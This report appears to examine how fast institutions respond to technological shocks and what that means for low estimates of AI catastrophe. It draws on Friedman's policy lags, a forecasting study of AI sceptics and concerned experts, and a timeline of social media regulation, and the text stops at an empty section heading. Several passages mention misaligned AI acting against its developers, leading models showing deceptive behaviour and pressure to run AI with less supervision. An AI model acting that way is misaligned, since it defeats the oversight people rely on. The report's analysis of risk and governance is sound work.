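# How fast institutions adapt to technological shocks, and what this implies for low estimates of AI catastrophe

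## What would it mean for institutions to respond in time?

Many people who think a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely expect governments, companies and markets to notice serious problems with the technology and correct them before the harm is irreversible.

The catastrophe here is existential, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A low estimate puts the chance of AI causing it this century at about one per cent or less, and forecasters who give low estimates often rely on both expectations. An institution here is a government, regulator, court, central bank, international body, company or market whose rules and routines shape how people act. A technological shock is a new technology or technique that spreads faster than the rules and habits that govern it. Examples include social media and the mortgage securities behind the 2008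 financial crisis. COVID-19, though not a technology, was a fast shock that tested many of the same institutions.

### The three lags

Economists studied the timing of official responses long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman warned that a government deficit might take so long to stimulate the economy that the stimulus would arrive after recovery had begun for other reasons, and would then add to the swings it was meant to dampen. He split the total delay into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Textbooks still teach the first part as the recognition lag, and Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* puts it at several months for some economic downturns.

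The same division works for technology, with different start and end points. Friedman measured from when the need arose, which is often impossible to date for a new technology, to when the economy responded. Here, the response lag runs from the first credible warning to when a response takes effect. It is the sum of three lags. The recognition lag runs from the warning until those with power to act accept that there is a problem. The decision lag runs from then until a formal decision, such as a statute, an order or a company's halt. The implementation lag runs from the decision until it binds and someone enforces it.

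In a hypothetical case, a company sells a cheap home battery, and a laboratory publishes evidence that its casing leaks a solvent into groundwater. The regulator disputes the finding for 18 months before accepting it. Nine months later, after hearings, it orders the casings out of use. The order gives owners and installers time to comply, so inspectors issue the first fines nine months after that. The response lag is 36 months, half of which was spent on recognizing the problem.

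Shortening one lag can lengthen another. Friedman thought that a central bank could buy or sell securities very promptly but that the economy would probably take longest to react to such purchases, while public spending was slow to start but took effect quickly once it had. He called this analysis highly conjectural, but his general point that the date of a decision is a poor guide to when anything changes does not depend on the details.

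### The response window

An institution responds in time when its response lag is shorter than the response window, which is the time from the first credible warning to the point after which nobody can undo the harm. Whether thirty-six months is fast enough therefore depends on the length of that window.

Climate scientists have proposed a similar test. In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues warned that parts of the Earth system may be closer to abrupt and irreversible change than politicians and economists had assumed. They define an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency, in a formula that the website Resilience reproduces. Risk is the probability of a bad outcome times its damage, and urgency is the reaction time divided by the time left to intervene. They write that "we have lost control" if the reaction time is longer than the time left.

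The lag is easier to observe than the window. A historian can date a lag from documents, but the window is usually visible only after it has closed, and its length depends on which harm one means. In the battery case, the window for preventing the first illness might be a few weeks, while the window for saving the region's water supply might be years. Most of what people call institutional success involves longer windows, where some damage is permanent for the victims but society recovers and writes better rules. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so a response that would only be late in other cases would fail completely.

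### How harm grows during a lag

Many harms grow while institutions deliberate. If a harm doubles every d years and institutions take L years to respond, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time.

Suppose 10,000 of the leaking batteries are in homes on the day of the warning, and the number doubles every nine months. It doubles four times during the 36-month lag, a 16-fold increase, so 160,000 batteries are leaking when inspectors issue their first fines. The number grows by a factor of 4 during recognition, 2 during decision and 2 during implementation. Saving a month at any stage therefore reduces the final total by the same proportion (about 7 per cent here), whether the regulator believes the laboratory sooner or shortens the grace period. This is true even though the absolute increase is much larger in the late months, with the last nine adding 80,000 batteries, as many as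 all the previous years together.

The formula also gives the window for responding. If the water supply can't be saved once 100,000 batteries are in use, the harm has to grow tenfold from its starting size, which takes log2(10) doublings, or about 3.3. At nine months per doubling, that is 30 months, and the regulator is six months late. If the number had doubled every twelve months, the window would have been 40 months, and the regulator would have been in time working at the same pace. Halving the doubling time halves the window, but a legislature's schedule doesn't shorten to match.

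The formula assumes that nobody limits the harm and that its doubling time stays constant. Real growth slows as a market fills up or as people change their behaviour on their own, so the formula exaggerates more over longer periods. It also fits badly where the damage comes all at once, because a single disastrous accident has no earlier, smaller version to count. In that case, the capability that makes the accident possible grows instead, and the time to respond may run out while the recorded harm is still close to zero.

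### Emergency response and structural reform

Institutions respond to shocks in two ways. An emergency response is a quick action under existing powers that limits damage already under way, such as a bailout, a lockdown or a company's halt to the training of an AI model. Structural reform is a lasting change to rules or organizations, meant to prevent the damage from recurring. In the battery case, the order against the casings is an emergency response, even though it took over two years. A law requiring every new casing to pass a leak test before sale would be structural reform.

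A society can be quick at emergency response and slow at structural reform. In an emergency, someone already holds the power to act, often a single official or board. The damage is visible enough to quiet objections, and the measure is easier to accept because it is temporary. Structural reform usually needs new legal powers, so many people who disagree about what those powers should be have to consent. *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, by the law professor Wulf Kaal, lists some of the obstacles in the United States: party gridlock, legislators who cannot agree on how to update an old statute, and the growing burden of evidence that agencies must meet before they can issue a rule. Kaal adds that legislatures tend to need a crisis before they act at all. If so, a good emergency response may delay reform by ending the crisis that would have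 forced it.

How fast institutions act in an emergency is therefore weak evidence of how fast they can reform. Emergency action can still matter a great deal, since a halt or a lockdown can allow time for slower work. But this happens only if institutions already have the power to act on the source of the harm, and if people can stop the harm after it has begun.

Reform made in advance can shorten later emergencies. Friedman's proposal centered on this idea. Under rules fixed beforehand, tax receipts would fall and benefit payments would rise automatically in a recession, without any official having to notice it first. This would remove the recognition lag, and good administration could make the second lag, between recognition and action, negligible. The equivalent for a dangerous technology would be a rule that triggers a halt when a test result crosses a set threshold. Somebody would still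 have to choose the threshold and pass the rule in advance, which would take as long as structural reform usually does.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, edited a book on it with Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He later defined the problem in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a fast-developing technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The writer Larry Downes described the mechanism more boldly in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The Technology Liberation Front, a blog generally hostile to technology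 regulation, quotes his line with approval.

Courts have run into the same difficulty. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged monopoly in 2001, the conduct at issue was about six years old, which the judges called close to an eternity in the computer industry. Old rules can also be too strict. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Researchers soon found traces of possible carcinogens in most food, but Congress did not update the rule until 1996.

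In *Regulating for the future*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, blames part of this on governments' tendency to "set and forget" their regulations, and says its members remain weak at checking how rules have worked in practice. Marchant's remedy is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces. These are faster to write and change, but they are also easy to ignore. He and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

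### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster institutions would not solve the whole problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. He also argued that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

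The first half lengthens the recognition lag, because the evidence that would persuade an official does not exist yet. The second half lengthens the decision and implementation lags, because by then people have built businesses and habits around the technology and will defend them. So a government may face a long argument about whether there is a problem, a long fight about what to do, or one after the other.

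Societies have controlled some technological risks, which contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, credits industrial democracies with remarkable success since the 1970s, especially where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. Regulators did clean up cars, for example, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. But the article counts late control as success only if the delay causes no sudden collapses or irreversible changes in nature. This condition is equivalent to the response window, and it matters more than the past successes when reasoning about extinction. The article also counts diffuse, weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

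Another reply is that delay can be the right choice. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance: the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator who waits keeps that right and learns more before using it, whereas a premature rule may address the wrong problem and be hard to repeal. Waiting also need not leave AI unregulated. Rinehart counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to consumer protection and product recall powers. The argument is sound for ordinary harms about which information is poor and improving, but it assumes that the option will still exist later. Where the damage is irreversible, waiting can remove the option, which strengthens the case for early action even under uncertainty. Rinehart's answer for existential risks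 is that detection matters more than prevention, which works only if detection comes early enough to leave time for every step that must follow.

Another post on the Technology Liberation Front makes the more radical objection that technology cannot outpace society at all, because people adopt new tools only as fast as they can adapt to them. It cites a remark by the economist Robin Hanson in support. This is plausible for products that millions of people must choose to use, but much less so for a system that a few laboratories can build and run without waiting for anyone else to adapt.

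Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised not only watching for errors but also keeping alternatives available, preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and stopping any one design from becoming entrenched. Most of these measures would give institutions more time to respond without making them respond faster, and a slow institution may find it easier to gain time than to speed up.

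### Dating a lag

The same institution can look prompt or negligent depending on which dates are used to measure its response. The battery regulator could truthfully report that it issued an order within nine months of accepting the evidence. But the first fines came three years after the laboratory's warning. A critic might instead count from a chemist's conference paper, five years before the warning, which noted that the solvent passes through plastic, and claim a delay of eight years.

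In every case, from social media to the AI incidents of 2026, response time is the time between the first documented credible warning and first enforcement. A credible warning is a dated statement, by someone with relevant expertise or access to the data, that names the harm and its cause. (The chemist's paper does not qualify because it did not mention groundwater.) The date of the formal decision is that of the statute, order or halt. First enforcement is when the decision binds and someone applies it. For a company that halts its own work, this is the day the work stops.

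Promises and consultations do not count as a response in this report. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on AI in robots and other machines, also excludes public statements but counts the opening of a formal regulatory review. The rule here is stricter because a review may lead to no action.

Measuring the lag from the first credible warning to enforcement has its own biases. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the false alarms that the same officials received around the same time, so a long lag is weak evidence that anyone was to blame. Enforcement also comes before any fall in the harm, so the rule leaves out Friedman's third lag and makes institutions look somewhat faster than they are. Some responses never come, and the measured lag is then only a minimum. Marchant recalled in 2021 that people had been calling for binding law on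 nanotechnology 15 years earlier, and that the United States still had none specific to it. If those calls count as the first credible warning, the lag was already at least 15 years and had not ended.

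## Which low estimates of AI catastrophe count on institutions responding?

The most detailed evidence on why people give low estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments for AI risk.

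*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller follow-up study that tested this explanation. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other experts whom FRI expected to put it above 10 per cent. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent one-on-one every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,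 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics' median. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent, so at least one exceeded the low-estimate threshold of about one per cent.

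FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so their medians don't show what experts in general believe. The study is more useful for the reasons they gave. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments fairly accurately, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues list four key drivers of the disagreement. One is how adequately society will respond to dangers from advanced AI. The others are how soon AI will far surpass people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult.

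Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

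Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be difficult because a disaster might not reach places such as the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, which is accessible only by air or sea, or the villages of Papua New Guinea, where over seven million people live by subsistence farming. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1 per cent, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32 per cent. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors therefore probably explains part of the sceptics' low estimate of existential catastrophe, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that the sceptics may also have expected society to respond well to an extreme catastrophe.

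If a sceptic believes that powerful AI is centuries away, that lethal goals are rare and that some people would survive almost anything, they could expect institutions to fail for decades and still give an estimate far below one per cent.

### The arguments about society's response

The sceptics who expected an adequate response thought that AI safety would attract a great deal of attention by default, and that testers and hackers, including some working for governments, would probe any system that controlled something critical. One sceptic, with the alias Kim, had become more confident that AI would be regulated since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4: "The more powerful AI becomes, the more everyone in the world will care."

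Another argument was that governments usually regulate effectively. The report's example is self-driving cars, which cautious regulators slowed down. This is weak support because it comes from a single remark by an FRI moderator, and because keeping a car off public roads is simpler than judging a general-purpose AI model.

A sceptic with the alias James compared humanity to an immune system, because harm caused by an AI provokes people into preventing something worse. James would therefore not raise an estimate of catastrophe merely because an AI had caused damage. Part of the defence would be other AIs that hunt for misaligned AIs, those that act against their developers' or users' intentions. Some writers use the term "sleepwalk bias" for the opposite assumption, that people will drift into a disaster they can see coming.

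James also described a warning paradox, in which people respond more seriously to AI the more they worry about it. Safety researchers' high estimates were therefore part of the reason for James's low one. James admitted that it was perhaps unwise to be more confident in the researchers' progress than they were. The reasoning also works only while many people reject it, because policymakers who adopted James's estimate and relaxed would remove the worry that justified it.

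The concerned group answered with the record on nuclear weapons and climate change. A participant under the alias Riley said that the world had come very close to nuclear war several times and that efforts to stop the weapons' spread had only partly worked. Riley added that the response to climate change had been poor, even though many people believed, possibly wrongly, that it would cause extinction. A sceptic could take the nuclear record as evidence that institutions do cope, since none of the close calls led to nuclear war. Riley also made a more general claim, that "regulation usually happens years after the first problems arise", which is easier to test.

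The group's remaining argument was about incentives: developers gain by letting AI systems act with less supervision, and models may spread to less careful organizations. Riley explained that even a company that saw the danger might go ahead, because it would keep the rewards of success while everyone would share the harm from failure. If ten companies each think their own project has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, each might accept that risk for a good chance of enormous wealth. But if the risks are independent, the companies together create a risk of nearly 5 per cent.

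James and Riley reach different conclusions, but both expect institutions to act after something has gone wrong. James's argument requires early harms to be small enough to survive and the response to take effect before a fatal one, so the response lag must be shorter than the response window. The argument fits best with a gradual takeoff, in which AI becomes very powerful over several years and weaker systems are visibly in use first.

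Some of the concerned participants also counted on institutions to respond. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the study, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because the shift in public opinion made a coordinated slowdown of AI research more likely. Another went from 21 to 18 per cent after concluding that the EU and the United States would probably adopt some regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. All three were reacting to attention, public statements or rules they expected, which suggests that the recognition lag was ending but the decision and implementation lags were still to come.

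### How much the sceptics rely on institutions

Near the end of the study, FRI asked for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics gave six kinds of argument, and only one was about safeguards. It was that people will probably solve the problems of aligning and controlling AI. The sceptics also argued that extinction by 2100 would take many failures in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. They saw no strong evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, and they thought 2100 was too early for AI to be that dangerous.

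When the concerned participants summarized the sceptics' case, they emphasized society's response more than the sceptics did. They said the sceptics believe that dangers will become apparent before they are critical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. Critics of low estimates may therefore overrate how much those estimates depend on institutions.

FRI also asked how the answers to shorter-term questions would change each person's estimate. On a question labelled "AI regulation", all 11 concerned participants said that a "yes" would make them less worried, but only six of the 11 sceptics agreed. The other five said it would make no difference, though a forecaster already close to zero has little room to go lower. On a question labelled "Public concern", seven sceptics said that a "yes" would make them more worried and only one said less. If most sceptics were relying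 on the warning paradox, we would expect public concern to make them less worried, unless they took it mainly as a sign that AI had become more dangerous.

At least one sceptic, Blake, gave a low estimate, about one in a thousand, while doubting the safeguards. Blake told an opponent, Wesley, that existing safeguards did not seem sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time, and expected the effort to be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley could not see how this led to one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for the many outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in 99 per cent of those outcomes. They did not settle this on the call.

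Other sceptics relied on institutions in arguments that seem to be about something else. Ike thought humanity would be hard to kill partly because some people live in remote villages, but also because armies, intelligence agencies and corporations would fight a misaligned AI. Arguments from long timelines can also assume that institutions will respond. If AI does not overtake people until 2450, an institutional lag of 15 or 20 years may do no harm, but somebody still has to use the extra time. The four sources of disagreement are therefore not fully independent, and a forecaster who comes to trust institutions less may have to reconsider more than one.

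### Resilience and AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an argument that depends more on institutions than those of most of FRI's sceptics. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades, because people and organizations change their habits slowly. They give no probability of catastrophe and think such numbers lack a sound basis, so they are not strictly offering a low estimate. But they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies.

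Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to correct many problems themselves, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to deal with the rest. Their example, like the FRI moderator's, is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They expect AI in general to face similar tests. A system that misread its instructions dangerously would fail in minor jobs, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with important ones. This works if the fault shows early. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, which could hide a fault, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI.

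For shocks that nobody foresees, they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage. Examples include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Like Friedman's automatic tax and benefit rules, these measures have to be in place before the emergency. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that institutions will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts".

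Narayanan and Kapoor do not take an institutional response for granted. In their 2025 essay, they conceded that regulators had been slow to act on social media, and that very rapid adoption of AI could prevent regulators from intervening until it was too late, although the two had seen no such adoption in high-stakes work. They were blunter in a second essay for the Knight Institute, in May 2026. Resilience requires a government to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate its agencies, and they called the American record on this "underwhelming". They blamed veto points, places where someone can block a decision, which had accumulated over decades. They also pointed out that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it.

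The same essay implies that institutions would have to respond quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models trail the most capable ones by months, so restricting the leading models gains little time. Schools, hospitals and power grids would have to strengthen their defences within those months or earlier. As a precedent, they cite the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites until software companies improved their security. Society recovered from those attacks, which makes them a poor guide to an engineered pandemic. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten controls on these now. They may well be right, but their answer again depends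 on governments acting in time.

### Who relies on institutions most

Rinehart, who puts detection ahead of prevention for existential risks, also relies heavily on institutions. None of these people has said how much of their confidence comes from institutions, so the order below is a judgement based on their arguments.

| Who | Reliance | What institutions would have to do | Other grounds for confidence |
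|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | Heavy | Detect an existential risk early, then act on it | Waiting yields better information |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on misuse | Heavy | Build defences before dangerous capabilities spread | Defenders can use AI too |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on misalignment | Considerable | Keep unreliable systems away from important decisions | Slow adoption; doubt that the risk is real |
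| James | Considerable | React to early harms before a fatal one | Human-level AI is far off; extinction is hard to cause |
| Ike | Partial | Fight a misaligned AI | People live in many remote places; AI may have no reason to kill them |
| Blake | Slight | Very little | Extinction would take many unlikely steps |

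## How long did it take to regulate social media?

Riley, a concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, claimed that regulation usually comes years after the first problems arise. Social media is a good test of this claim because the warnings, laws and penalties all have dates. About two thirds of the world's people now use social media, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*. Two of its harms have been documented for years: the spread of incitement and political manipulation, and damage to children and teenagers.

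### The rules the platforms inherited

Two American laws were already in place when the large platforms appeared. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed in a post can usually sue only its author. Congress was thinking of message boards, which did not select what each reader saw.

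The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and accepting whatever birth date a child entered. Regulators enforced the Act, notably with a $170 million penalty against YouTube in 2019, but it does not regulate how platforms are designed, and it does not protect teenagers.

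### Incitement and manipulation

Reuters reported in 2018 that Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, had met a Facebook vice-president in November 2013 to discuss hate speech on the platform in Myanmar. In 2015 an entrepreneur working in Myanmar told Facebook staff that the platform could play the part radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. In 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook banned the army's commander in August 2018.

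The warnings about elections came later. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data harvested from unwitting Facebook users. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had tried to influence the 2016 presidential election, partly through social media. Officials did little about Cambridge Analytica until March 2018, when a former employee revealed the scale of the harvest, which Facebook put at up to 87 million people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needed no new law to act, because it already had an order binding Facebook to its privacy promises. It announced a $5 billion penalty in July 2019, and a judge approved the settlement in April 2020, four years and four months after the *Guardian*'s story. The Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill to make online political advertising more transparent, never became law.

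Germany was the first large democracy to pass a broad law against online hate. In September 2015, as hateful posts about refugees multiplied, its justice minister set up a task force with Facebook and other companies, but later decided that the companies were removing too few of the posts. In June 2017 parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint. The Federal Office of Justice issued the first fine in July 2019, ordering Facebook to pay €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

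The European Commission, the EU's executive, started with a voluntary code on hate speech in May 2016. It proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025 for a misleading checkmark for verified accounts, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. This was the first fine under the DSA. It came twelve years after Callan's meeting and did not punish incitement. TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash* reported that a separate inquiry into illegal content and manipulation on X was continuing.

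### Harm to minors

In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report telling doctors about cyberbullying and "Facebook depression" among teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. Other researchers disputed the term, but the report identified a harm and a cause, so the delay in regulation could be counted from then. By a stricter standard, the count might start in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. In one internal slide, company researchers concluded that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls.

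The British government proposed a legal duty of care for platforms in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The duties to protect children applied from July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued its first fine under the Act in October 2025, against the message board 4chan for ignoring a request for information. Parliament had already voted in 2017 to make pornography sites check ages, but the government dropped that plan in 2019 without enforcing it.

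Australia gave a commissioner powers over cyberbullying in 2015, but a minimum age for social media reached national politics only in 2024. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the proposal to a plan by Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife had urged him to act. The prime minister promised a national law in September 2024, and parliament passed one in November, about a week after its introduction. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. In October 2026, the communications minister said she expected court action against five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*, but no court had yet penalized any.

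The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, although in 2025 it required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable measures against harms such as eating disorders and addictive design. It passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but stalled in the House of Representatives (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, 2026). In June 2026, after more than four years of debate by Bernard's count (*Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, 2026), the House passed a package containing its own version of KOSA, 267–117. A Senate sponsor called the House text "toothless" because it removed the duty of care, and in August a Senate committee advanced a stronger bill.

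American states and private plaintiffs got further than Congress by suing. Where they could, they avoided Section 230 by challenging features such as autoplay and infinite scroll instead of users' posts. State attorneys general began a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and dozens of states sued Instagram's owner, Meta, in October 2023. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly all of them for up to $18 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how teenagers use its platforms, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). $5 billion of that depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar deals.

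Juries have also begun to decide cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies appealed. New Mexico won more than $940 million over sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that a judge there ordered a further $25 billion penalty in October, in a separate case over data privacy and hate speech. Meta is contesting both New Mexico outcomes. More than 3,300 suits by young people and their families remain in the California state courts, and over 1,000 school districts have sued. The companies deny causing a mental health crisis.

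### The lags in years

The table counts calendar months from November 2013 for incitement and from March 2011 for harm to minors, converted to years. The date in each cell is when that lag ended. For Congress, the recognition lag ends with Haugen's testimony to the Senate in October 2021. For the states, filing their suit counts as the decision.

| Response | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
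|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement: Germany's NetzDG | 1.8 (Sept 2015) | 1.8 (June 2017) | 2.1 (July 2019) | 5.7 |
| Incitement: EU's DSA | 2.5 (May 2016) | 6.4 (Oct 2022) | 3.2 (Dec 2025) | 12.1 |
| Minors: UK Online Safety Act | 8.1 (Apr 2019) | 4.5 (Oct 2023) | 2.0 (Oct 2025) | 14.6 |
| Minors: Australia's minimum age | 13.5 (Sept 2024) | 0.2 (Nov 2024) | At least 1.9 (no penalty by Oct 2026) | At least 15.6 |
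| Minors: US states' suit against Meta | 10.7 (Nov 2021) | 1.9 (Oct 2023) | 2.8 (Aug 2026) | 15.4 |
| Minors: US Congress (KOSA) | 10.6 (Oct 2021) | At least 4.8 (no law by Aug 2026) | Not begun | At least 15.4 |

The totals depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from the leak of September 2021, the British lag falls to 4.1 years and the US states' lag to 4.9. Counting from the 2016 election, Germany took 2.7 years and the EU 9.1. Even these shorter lags are years long, and most of them make the institutions look faster than they were, because the first British, German and EU fines were for failures of paperwork or transparency.

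In every case about minors, recognizing the problem took longest. Once politicians had accepted it, Australia took two months to legislate. In 2019, 20 days after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Australia made it a crime for platforms to leave up footage of extreme violence. Legislatures can therefore pass laws quickly when a shock has removed most of the opposition, though enforcement still takes time.

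### Why it took so long

Researchers disagreed about whether social media was harming teenagers. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Results from such surveys depend on which questions researchers combine and which factors they control for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible combinations. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. This is strong evidence against a large average effect, but correlations cannot establish causes, and an average can hide severe harm to a few. The study also covered screen use in general, not just social media.

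*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, found evidence that Facebook caused students' mental health to worsen. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so the economists could compare changes in mental health at colleges with and without it. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. But most of the students were adults, and they used a much simpler product than today's. The two studies can both be right if the average harm is real but small, though even a small average harm is large in total when billions of people use the product.

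The companies could have reduced this uncertainty. Haugen's documents showed that Facebook had privately studied its effects on teenagers, and the EU fined X partly for obstructing researchers.

Free speech law was another obstacle. American platforms can invoke the First Amendment as well as Section 230, and some critics with no stake in the industry share their concerns. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, argues that age checks would force people to hand over identity documents, according to Engadget's *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*. France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a hate speech law in 2020. Australia's minimum age for social media faces a challenge in its High Court, and 4chan unsuccessfully sued Ofcom in the United States.

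The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, opposes KOSA, but Engadget lists Apple, Microsoft, X and Snap among its supporters, so the industry was divided. The American government also put pressure on the EU. It called the fine on X censorship and barred one of the architects of Europe's digital laws from entering the United States, as inSüdthüringen's *EU-Kommission* reported. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, complains that the Commission announced its landmark decision in a Friday afternoon press release and would not publish the full text.

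Some of the delay was procedural. After the two-year X case, the Commission's technology chief promised faster decisions. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the next fine, €200 million against the shopping site Temu, came in May 2026, about 19 months after proceedings opened. But the Commission's investigation of Meta, which began in April 2024, did not produce preliminary findings on scam advertisements until December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). A final decision was still months away.

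### Growth during the wait

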